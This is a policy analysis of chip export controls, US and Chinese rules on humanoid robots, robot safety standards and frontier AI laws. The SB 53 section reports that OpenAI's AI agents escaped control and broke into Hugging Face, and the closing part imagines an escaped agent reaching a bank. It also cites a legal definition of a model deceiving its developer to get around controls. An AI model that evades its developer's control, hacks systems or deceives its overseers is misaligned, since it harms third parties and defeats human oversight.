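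Under a Malaysian law, inspectors could enter a data centre, count its chips and compare the total with import records, which American licences cannot provide for. This is the check that exposed the gap at Megaspeed. Malaysian inspectors might be less willing to do it if it mainly drove away a third or more of the industry's customers. The United States could offer faster licences to countries that carry out such inspections, much as it gave exemptions to Japan and the Netherlands.

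### What would settle the argument

Better evidence should appear during 2027, because the rule gives existing operators a clear deadline. The signs in the table are based partly on Garcia Herrero's list of what to watch.

| Evidence | What would favour the controls | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China | It rises well above the normal price | It stays close to the normal price |
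| Huawei's output | It stalls when the stockpiled memory runs out | It grows faster than known memory supplies allow |
| Chinese tenants who leave Southeast Asia | They cancel or shrink their training runs | They do the same work in China or at sites with no licence |
| Malaysian and Chinese trade records | The gap in server trade narrows | The gap widens, or a similar one appears in another country |
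| Licence decisions | Operators report large training runs as a condition | BIS refuses almost everyone, or approves applications without checking ownership |
| Use of the delay | Developers and network owners fix weaknesses before rivals catch up | They do no more safety work than before |

A single indicator could be misleading. Black-market prices might fall because Huawei's chips have improved, because smuggling has become easier or because BIS has licensed more H200s, and each cause would have different implications for policy. An analyst would also need figures from before 19 November for comparison. Rental prices and Malaysia's monthly server imports are the easiest to collect. The baseline should cover at least the previous year, because some companies may have rushed to buy chips when they heard that the rule was coming.

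## Controlling robots and their parts

The United States can control AI chips made in Taiwan because they depend on American technology. It has much less power over humanoid robots, since most come from Chinese factories that could build many of them without American parts. But it can keep robots out of its own market, and China can stop robots and parts from leaving the country. Both governments wrote rules to do this in the second half of 2026.

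An import ban protects only the country that imposes it. Even if Americans had bought every humanoid that Chinese makers seem to have exported in the first half of 2026, a US ban would have affected only about a fifth of world shipments. A Chinese export control could cover all the humanoids that leave China, but the one China has written covers almost none of them.

### The American import ban

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that can't get this authorisation. The FCC (2026) explained that a group of security agencies convened by the White House had judged the robots an unacceptable risk, and that the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 then required it to list them.

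The ban covers far more than humanoids and four-legged robots. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), it applies to ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), can work at a distance from their operator, and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. That includes many robot vacuum cleaners. The ban does not cover fixed factory arms, drones, medical devices or connected cars.

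"New" refers to the model, so companies can go on importing and selling units of any model the FCC authorised before 28 July. But they can't change a model's hardware without a waiver. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC granted the first such waiver in October, and TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that it went to Intel for foreign-made factory robots. Until at least 1 January 2029, a separate FCC waiver allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers. Sidley notes that without this waiver, an authorised robot could not have received even a minor security patch.

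A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its parts. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Parts from allies count as foreign, so a German or Japanese robot faces the same ban as a Chinese one.

The law firms disagree about whether products sold off the shelf are exempt from the parts test, which could be a large exception. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says they are, in which case a company might only need to assemble a Chinese kit in Texas. But K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites FCC guidance that American parts must exceed 65 per cent. A maker would be unwise to rely on the exception until the FCC confirms it.

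A foreign maker can also ask the Department of War for "conditional approval". It has until 1 January 2028 to apply, and must say how many Americans it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

Research laboratories may also soon find it harder to import robots. The FCC has proposed lowering the limit on foreign robots imported for research from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American developers of embodied AI depend heavily on Chinese robots. A developer that wanted 200 identical machines to collect training data would far exceed the proposed limit.

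### China's Announcement No. 63

On 30 November, China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration (2026) published Announcement No. 63, which requires licences to export some legged robots, their joints, and related software and know-how. It takes effect on 29 December, so nobody has yet seen how officials will apply it.

A robot in the controlled category needs a licence if it reaches any one of these thresholds. A wheel-legged robot has wheels at the ends of its legs.

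| Property | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works steadily in extreme temperatures | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Radio set or satellite link |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
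| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Length of jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Height it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Meeting one threshold is enough to require a licence, so a light robot is not necessarily exempt. A 15 kg robot dog that can climb 30 cm, less than the height of two ordinary stairs, would need a licence, although a headline in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, said that light civilian products would be unaffected. The weight limit is also slightly unclear, because the ministry measures the heavier figure "at rated load", which might include what the robot is carrying.

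A note under the thresholds in the ministry's text excludes one-legged and two-legged robots from the hardware category, unless they can be joined together into a controlled machine. A 100 kg humanoid is therefore exempt, but a pair of two-legged units that lock together into a heavy four-legged robot is not. Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, and TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) both read the note this way. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots, robot joints* (2026) instead describes small humanoids as below the weight limit, which wrongly implies that a heavy one would need a licence.

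The confusion is understandable, because the announcement defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs. The rules on software and know-how cover every type of robot that fits this broad definition, including humanoids. Exporters will need licences for specially designed operating systems, simulators, systems that link robots to the cloud, and systems that collect data and train models. The list of know-how includes robot hands, flexible joints, sensors, navigation and the coordination of several robots. Know-how about controlling movement is exempt if the recipient uses it for basic research.

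A humanoid on an ordinary wheeled base does not move on legs, so on a plain reading even its software is outside the rules. A company could sell the same arms, hands and training system on wheels, although officials might object if the software had been written for a legged model.

Exporters of robots that fall just short of the limits must declare to customs that the robots are not controlled and list their specifications. Customs can hold a shipment if it doubts the specifications.

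### Testing two robots and a joint

A joint needs a Chinese licence only if it is specially designed for a robot that is itself controlled, and if it exceeds two torque limits. Its maximum torque, or twisting force, must be more than 200 newton-metres, enough to hold up about 20 kg at the end of a one-metre arm. It must also produce more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight.

Suppose an American company wants to buy a joint that produces 250 newton-metres and weighs 2 kg. Its torque density is:

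250 ÷ 2 = 125 newton-metres per kilogram

The joint exceeds both limits, but whether it needs a licence depends on the robot it was designed for. The table compares the joint with two complete robots, using specifications assumed for illustration.

| Product | American rule | Chinese hardware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small Unitree humanoid, 35 kg, 7 km/h | Banned if it is a new model, allowed if the FCC authorised it before 28 July | No licence, because it has two legs |
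| Four-legged robot, 90 kg with battery, 15 km/h | Same as above | Licence, because of its weight |
| The joint, designed for a humanoid | No ban on the joint alone | No licence, because humanoids are not controlled |
| The joint, designed for the 90 kg robot | No ban on the joint alone | Licence |

The American rule could still discourage the company from buying the joint. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up at least 40 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a company that imports all of them cannot get the American share above 60 per cent. The robot would fail the 65 per cent test and count as foreign, even though workers in Ohio built it.

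The company could assemble its own actuators from Chinese magnets and gears. The procurement rules that the FCC borrowed generally apply based on where a part was made, not where its components came from. The ban may therefore bring actuator assembly to the United States without ending US dependence on China for the components.

### Magnets and onboard computers

A company that builds motors in the United States will probably worry more about magnets than about Announcement No. 63. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and some of the magnets that contain them. The restricted magnets include neodymium magnets with added dysprosium or terbium, which keep their strength when a motor gets hot. That month Elon Musk said China wanted assurances that the magnets for Tesla's Optimus robot would not be put to military use.

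China announced much broader rare-earth rules in October 2025, covering even some foreign products with small amounts of Chinese material. After a deal with Donald Trump, it suspended them until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover the April 2025 licence requirements, which had no end date, so a motor maker should still plan on needing a licence. The trade truce now ends on 10 January 2027, so a buyer should also check whether China has extended the suspension to that date.

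Chinese officials generally have 45 working days to decide on a licence for goods with both civilian and military uses. A motor maker with less than about nine weeks of magnets in stock might have to stop production while it waits. The April 2025 list covers magnet materials but not finished motors, so a complete Chinese joint may be easier to import than the magnets needed to make one. That works against the American rule, which rewards companies for making joints in the United States.

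The United States could respond by restricting the onboard computers that it sells to Chinese robot makers. Nvidia advertises its Jetson Thor at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but half of that comes from a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. Without the shortcut, its TPP, the measure used in the chip rules, is:

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The October 2023 chip rules exempted a chip from the main controls if it was not designed or marketed for data centres and its total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Officials could bring Jetson Thor under the controls by lowering that limit or by requiring a licence for any chip going into a humanoid.

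Such a control would meet few of the conditions that make chip controls work. Simple robots such as the G1 already run on Chinese processors. Jetson Thor cost roughly $3,000 at launch, less than a tenth of the price of a top data-centre chip, and each robot needs only one, so officials would have to watch for many small shipments. A ban might slow the most capable Chinese humanoids for a while, but Beijing could respond by refusing export licences for magnets.

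### Security, industry or bargaining?

American officials supported the import ban because they feared that attackers could use robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines, and that relying on foreign robots would leave the economy and the armed forces vulnerable if supplies stopped. K&L Gates notes that the agencies cited incidents including a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed cameras, microphones and floor plans in thousands of homes. The agencies also cited the Unitree flaws that researchers had disclosed in 2025.

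The ban is poorly designed to prevent hacking. It excludes a well-secured robot from Germany but could admit one built in Ohio from American parts and running software written in Shenzhen, because the test does not cover who wrote the software. The Commerce Department's rule for connected cars fits the stated danger better, since it targets links to China or Russia. The FCC's fact sheet says the ban does not affect federal government purchases, an odd gap if spying is the main concern. The Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* says a separate bill would stop the government from buying most Chinese humanoids.

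The supply argument, where industrial policy and security overlap, is stronger. A country that makes its own robots can't be cut off from them in a war. That would justify asking applicants for factory plans, but not treating Japanese and Chinese parts as equally risky. Robbins (2026), testifying to Congress for the trade group AUVSI, argued for restrictions based on risk and for public investment in magnets and other inputs. AUVSI's members could gain from both, but the argument about magnets is sound, because an import ban doesn't by itself create domestic magnet production.

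China's commerce ministry called the American ban protectionist and threatened to respond, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*. On 5 August the ministry tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, a Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported. The Chinese law firm Han Kun describes China's reaction to the FCC's measures as a series of reciprocal countermeasures.

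Announcement No. 63 is harder to classify. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry said the robots could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. The hardware thresholds fit that explanation well, because an army would want a robot that can carry a load, survive the cold and communicate beyond the range of Wi-Fi, and four-legged robots currently do this better than humanoids. The rule also applies to every destination, which makes it an imprecise way to punish the United States.

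The rules on software and know-how are much broader than bomb disposal would require. They cover robot hands and the systems that train control models, which a foreign competitor would need to catch up with Unitree or AgiBot. Leaving out finished humanoids also suits China's industry. In March the ministry had published an export guide for robot makers, which put China's 2025 robot exports at $1.74 billion, up 52 per cent. The rules are consistent with a government wanting to sell robots abroad but keep the ability to make them at home.

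Bargaining could also be a motive, since the rule takes effect 12 days before the trade truce ends. The licence decisions should make the motives clearer. If officials refuse armies and approve civilian buyers everywhere, the security explanation will look right. If they refuse mainly American companies, that would suggest bargaining. If they approve robots but block training systems, that would suggest industrial protection. China could plausibly approve most civilian hardware and be slower to approve know-how, but failed trade talks could quickly change that.

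The American rule may also change. Morrison Foerster points out that the FCC narrowed its similar ban on foreign drones within two weeks. But Congress is considering the GUARD Act, which would start security reviews of humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other countries (The Washington Times, 2026).

### Robots already in use

Neither government's rule requires a maker to repair or recall a robot it has already sold. The American ban could also keep less secure designs on sale for longer. Suppose every robot of an authorised model contains the same secret key, as researchers found in the G1, and the best repair is a new security chip. The maker could keep selling the old version, but it would need a waiver to add the chip and a conditional approval to sell a safer successor.

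China's software rule might also delay repairs. It covers operating systems designed for legged robots and has no stated exemption for updates. If officials treat a security patch as an export, a company in Hangzhou could need a licence before fixing a humanoid in Hamburg. That would conflict with the rule's purpose of protecting security, and the ministry could prevent it by publishing an exemption before 29 December.

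Hardware limits are also a poor guide to what a robot will be able to do later. RAND has warned that combining very capable AI with agile, dexterous robots could create serious new dangers. A humanoid could leave China without a hardware licence and receive a much better control model a year later. Neither rule requires anyone to test the new model before the robot uses it in a shop or a home.

The rules do not address ordinary accidents either. China's 20 km/h limit determines only whether a four-legged robot needs an export licence. Once the robot is abroad, its owner can run it at full speed through a crowd unless local law forbids it.

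## Choosing safety standards that reach the builders

A government needs a safety standard that builders have to follow if it wants laboratories to contain their models during tests and robots to fall safely. Export controls and import bans determine only who can obtain a chip or a robot.

A standard can bind a company through the law of its host jurisdiction, conditions for selling in a large market, or an agreement among companies or governments. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. It records legal force separately from content, because a detailed recommendation can describe the same conduct as a law without creating a legal duty. A law's reach matters as much as its force, since a strict law does little about a developer that the government cannot inspect, fine or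 keep out of its market.

### When companies follow another country's rules

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which strict rules in a rich market spread to other places. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they wanted to sell there. Other states then copied the limits. Companies that had already paid to comply also had a reason to want the same rules for their competitors. Vogel found that German carmakers supported stricter limits in Europe after building cleaner cars for America.

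In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains when European Union rules change how companies make products worldwide. The EU needs a large market, regulators who can enforce the rules, and the political will to make them strict. It also has to regulate something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

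That last condition often fails. Suppose a Chinese company sells 10,000 humanoids a year, 1,000 of them in Europe, where it earns $2,000 on each. A new European safety rule adds $500 to the cost of a robot. (The figures are invented.)

| What the company could do | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule for every robot it makes | 10,000 × $500 = $5 million |
| Make a separate European version, at $2 million a year | $2 million + (1,000 × $500) = $2.5 million |
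| Stop selling in Europe | 1,000 × $2,000 = $2 million |

The company would leave Europe. If it earned $4,000 on each European robot, it would instead make a separate version for Europe. The rule would improve robots in other countries only if a separate version cost more than $4.5 million a year and the company earned more than $5 million from European sales.

Bradford's last condition holds better for training frontier models than for deploying them. Developers don't want to pay for a second training run just for Europe, but they can easily switch off a feature in one country. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese rules for public chatbots don't bind the company.

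A market rule is also hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the market. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download its open-weight models.

Neither effect covers a model that a laboratory uses only internally, or a robot that its maker sells only in its own country. About four-fifths of Chinese humanoids seem to be sold only in China.

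### Laws for frontier AI

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

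The law therefore covers a stage that market rules tend to miss. But lawmakers weakened it before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the narrower definition leaves out. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed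 to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents' behaviour met the deception condition.

A deadline that starts at discovery also depends on the developer noticing the incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. The complaint's front page cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which are far older than SB 53. General laws like these give a host government options that a narrow AI law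 does not.

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe as much as $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Act's extra duties for the most capable models generally start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, and following it. Those that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance some other way.

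China's 2023 rules on generative AI are binding too, but apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Many providers must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and much of that review concerns political content. The rules exempt research and development that involves no public service, so they would not cover a test like OpenAI's, or someone abroad who runs a downloaded Chinese model at home.

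### Promises by governments and companies

Voluntary agreements cover more of what happens inside AI laboratories than most laws do. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Later reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, in its place. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027.

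Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that no one knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it little access, and still meet its commitment.

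More countries back the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, but none of them hosts a leading American or Chinese laboratory. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The text was still open to new endorsements. A version published a day later, Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

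The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", and to support independent evaluation, but only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak to be effective. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

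The table shows which rules apply to the leading developers. Signatures on the EU code date from 2025.

| Developer | Law at home | Condition for selling abroad | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | SB 53 | EU AI Act; both signed the code | White House accord, Paris Call |
| Google | SB 53 | EU AI Act; signed the code | White House accord |
| Meta | SB 53 | EU AI Act; refused to sign the code | White House accord |
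| xAI | SB 53, through its work in California | EU AI Act; signed only the code's safety chapter | White House accord |
| Mistral | EU AI Act; signed the code | SB 53, if it trains a large enough model and does business in California | Paris Call |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | China's rules for public services | EU AI Act, if they offer models in Europe | Neither of these |

The gap in the last row is serious because Chinese companies release the best open-weight models. SB 53 has no clause that limits it to developers based in California, so on paper it could apply to them. In practice, a California court would need some connection between the company and the state, and the model would have to be large enough. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for pre-training its V3 model in 2024. Even if each chip had run at the H100's top 8-bit speed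 throughout, the total would have been:

2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a fifth of California's threshold, and the real figure was certainly lower. V3 is now old, and its successors may have used far more compute. Still, a threshold based on training compute favours developers who learn to get more capability from less compute, whether or not their models are safer.

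### Why a humanoid cannot simply be switched off

When a worker presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the power goes off and brakes hold the arm in place. But a humanoid that loses power may fall on the worker. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines this type of machine as one that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

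A standing robot behaves roughly like a broomstick balanced on its end. Without correction, a small lean grows as:

lean after t seconds ≈ starting lean × cosh(t × √(g / h))

In this formula, g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. If h is 0.9 metres, a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 27 degrees in one second, and the robot is then very hard to keep from falling. If the robot weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 5.6 kg weight dropped from ten metres.

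Locking the joints helps if the robot is standing squarely on both feet, but a robot locked in mid-step would topple. A better response is to crouch or kneel before cutting the power, though this takes time and depends on sensors, motors and software that may themselves have failed. If an attacker has taken over the robot, its software may not carry out the command to kneel.

A useful standard has to specify which failures the robot must survive, how quickly it must reach a stable position, and how far away people should stay until it does. Buyers currently have to settle most of this themselves. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that buyers bear the risk of injury and damage from falls, and that the lack of standards is among the most frequently mentioned barriers to large-scale use. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to want a standard, which they lack for most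 AI safety rules.

### Standards for robots that balance

Older robot standards each leave out some of the risks of humanoid robots. According to the ISO proposal that led to the new standard, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. A separate standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines. The engineering association IEEE (2025) also found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still.

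| Standard or law | Position in late 2026 | Main gap for humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1, balancing industrial robots | Committee draft out for comment by June | Covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | New edition in February 2025 | Does not cover the risks of walking |
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | Dates from 2014, with a revision under way | Does not cover industrial sites |
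| IEEE humanoid work | Report on future standards, September 2025 | A plan, with no requirements for makers yet |
| China's humanoid standards committee | Set up under the industry ministry | Its standards have no automatic force abroad |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covers only machines for the European market |

Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says that development of ISO's new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests it will be finished in mid-2028. Even if sales only stay at the 50,000 to 60,000 a year that seem likely for 2026, makers will ship another 80,000 to 95,000 humanoids before then, and the new standard would not require anyone to rebuild them.

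The draft will also miss many of the robots that the public meets, because it applies only where the public is kept out or restricted. Shops, theme parks and public venues account for most of the recent growth in sales. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, as in some demonstrations. Theme park visitors are untrained users, and Prather warns in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards body ASTM, that existing standards overlook such users as well as balance.

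Suppose a theme park in Spain buys a new 70 kg humanoid made in Shenzhen in March 2027. The EU Machinery Regulation would still require the maker to assess the robot's hazards and certify that it meets Europe's basic safety requirements. An independent body would have to check any safety function that relied on software that keeps learning. ISO 25785-1 would not help, because it would be unfinished and would not cover places open to the public. The maker could use parts of ISO 13482, but neither the park nor an inspector would have an agreed test for how the robot should fall.

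European law can eventually turn a voluntary standard into something close to a requirement. DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard, with work starting in January 2026. If the European Commission formally recognises it, regulators will presume that a robot built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker could still prove safety another way, but usually more slowly and with more risk. European adoption can be quick. CEN adopted the new edition of ISO 10218-1 as *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) within about a month of ISO (2025) publishing it.

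### Who writes the robot standards

These committees may end up setting the conditions for selling humanoids in Europe, so it matters whether one cluster dominates them. In ISO, each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A draft passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 countries voted, it would take seven objections to block a draft, so China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, would need six other countries to vote with it.

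Companies have more influence earlier, when experts write the text. About 40 to 50 of them attended a meeting in Barcelona, according to Werner in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*. Novanta, the American parent of the force-sensor maker ATI Industrial Automation, is a participant and could profit if the standard requires more sensors. According to The Robot Report, the convenor of the group that revised ISO 10218 came from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms. These examples suggest that established Western suppliers have a lot of influence in ISO, but it would take a full list of members to show that they dominate.

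China's own committee is much closer to its robot clusters. MERICS reports that the industry ministry set it up to oversee rule-setting for humanoids, and that its deputy heads include the founders of Unitree and AgiBot. These founders know better than most people how humanoids fail. But their companies would have to pay to meet strict requirements, and they could favour tests their robots already pass.

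If the two standards diverge, a maker might build one robot for China and another for Europe, as in the example with the $2 million version. But if Chinese experts help write the ISO text and Beijing adopts it, the same fall test could apply to most of the world's humanoids. That would be better than a stricter European standard that covers a few thousand robots.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

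Companies often warn they will leave if the rules are too strict. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris.

When companies move their headquarters, the engineers often stay. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, after Elon Musk had clashed with local officials over pandemic closures, but two years later it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. SpaceX announced a move to Texas in 2024 in protest at a California law about schools, but kept its large factory near Los Angeles. Manus moved both its legal seat and its staff to Singapore, but China still undid its sale to Meta.

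Testing is easier to move. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars because the company was testing them without a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor had promised lighter regulation. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there. Uber had by then obtained a California permit, so the state's rules had not made testing impossible.

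Frontier laboratories could also send a dangerous test to a data centre in another jurisdiction. A safety law should therefore apply to the company wherever it runs the test. SB 53 does this because its duties depend on the developer and the model, not on where the servers are. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco since the law took effect in January 2026. That is only weak evidence that strict rules don't drive companies away, because a maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly justify moving thousands of people.

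### Few builders and two powerful hosts

Agreement should be easier in a concentrated industry because fewer companies have to consent. The White House needed only six signatures to include the five developers with the most compute. As a rough illustration, if each company independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The chance that all of China's roughly 150 humanoid makers would agree is about one in seven million. Real companies watch one another's decisions, and a few large makers could set an example, but the larger number of companies still helps explain why a quick deal among robot makers is less likely.

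The Paris Call only partly supports the opposing claim that concentration gives host governments a veto. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it despite Washington's absence, so the United States had no veto over the promise itself, though it can still block the promise from becoming American law. The federal government can also override a state, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the White House accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation. For anyone who wants enforceable rules, the accord shows how far the host government was willing to go.

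Earlier agreements suggest that the veto is not always used. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, though these were also voluntary. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer was binding, and it covered a similarly concentrated industry. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply of the main chemicals. Agreement became much easier once DuPont and the American government supported limits. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

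Concentration therefore increases the effect of a host government's decision, whether it strengthens or weakens safety. For AI, the United States and China would both have to want binding limits, and the Montreal example suggests that market access could help bring in other countries. Until then, the EU can set conditions for the models and robots that companies want to sell in Europe, but it can do little about a model that never leaves an American or Chinese laboratory.

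### Export controls and shared safety work

Export controls can hinder safety work because explaining a technology may count as exporting it, but exemptions are possible. After the United States put Huawei under trade restrictions in 2019, some American companies held back at standards meetings that Huawei attended because they were unsure whether they could discuss technical details. The Commerce Department took about a year to issue an exemption for standards work, in 2020, and later broadened it. American controls on hacking tools also have exceptions for people who report software flaws or respond to attacks.

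China's rules create a comparable problem for robots. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain legged-robot software and know-how. A maker in Hangzhou that wants a German laboratory to test how its robot falls may have to send control software or design details, and the rules include no explicit exemption for safety testing. A separate Chinese regulation from 2021 bars people from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw like the one in the Unitree G1 could tell Unitree, but might break the law by warning a European regulator before the flaw was public.

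Testing of AI models is less affected, at least for American government evaluators, who can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, mainly because the companies keep the weights secret and do not serve China. Lifting export controls on chips would not change this.

The Paris Call relies on an existing network of government testing bodies to make results comparable between countries. The United States belongs to that network but did not sign the declaration, and China has neither joined the network nor signed. The signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents. They also saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no deadline for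 reporting an incident.

Ordinary confidentiality rules may be a bigger obstacle to sharing incident reports than export controls. SB 53 lets California pass a report to its legislature, governor and appropriate state agencies, and to the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. If OpenAI reported that an agent had escaped and reached a bank in Brazil, California could tell Washington, but Brazil would depend on Washington or OpenAI to pass on the warning. California could fix this by adding affected foreign governments to the list, with the same trade secret protection it already requires.
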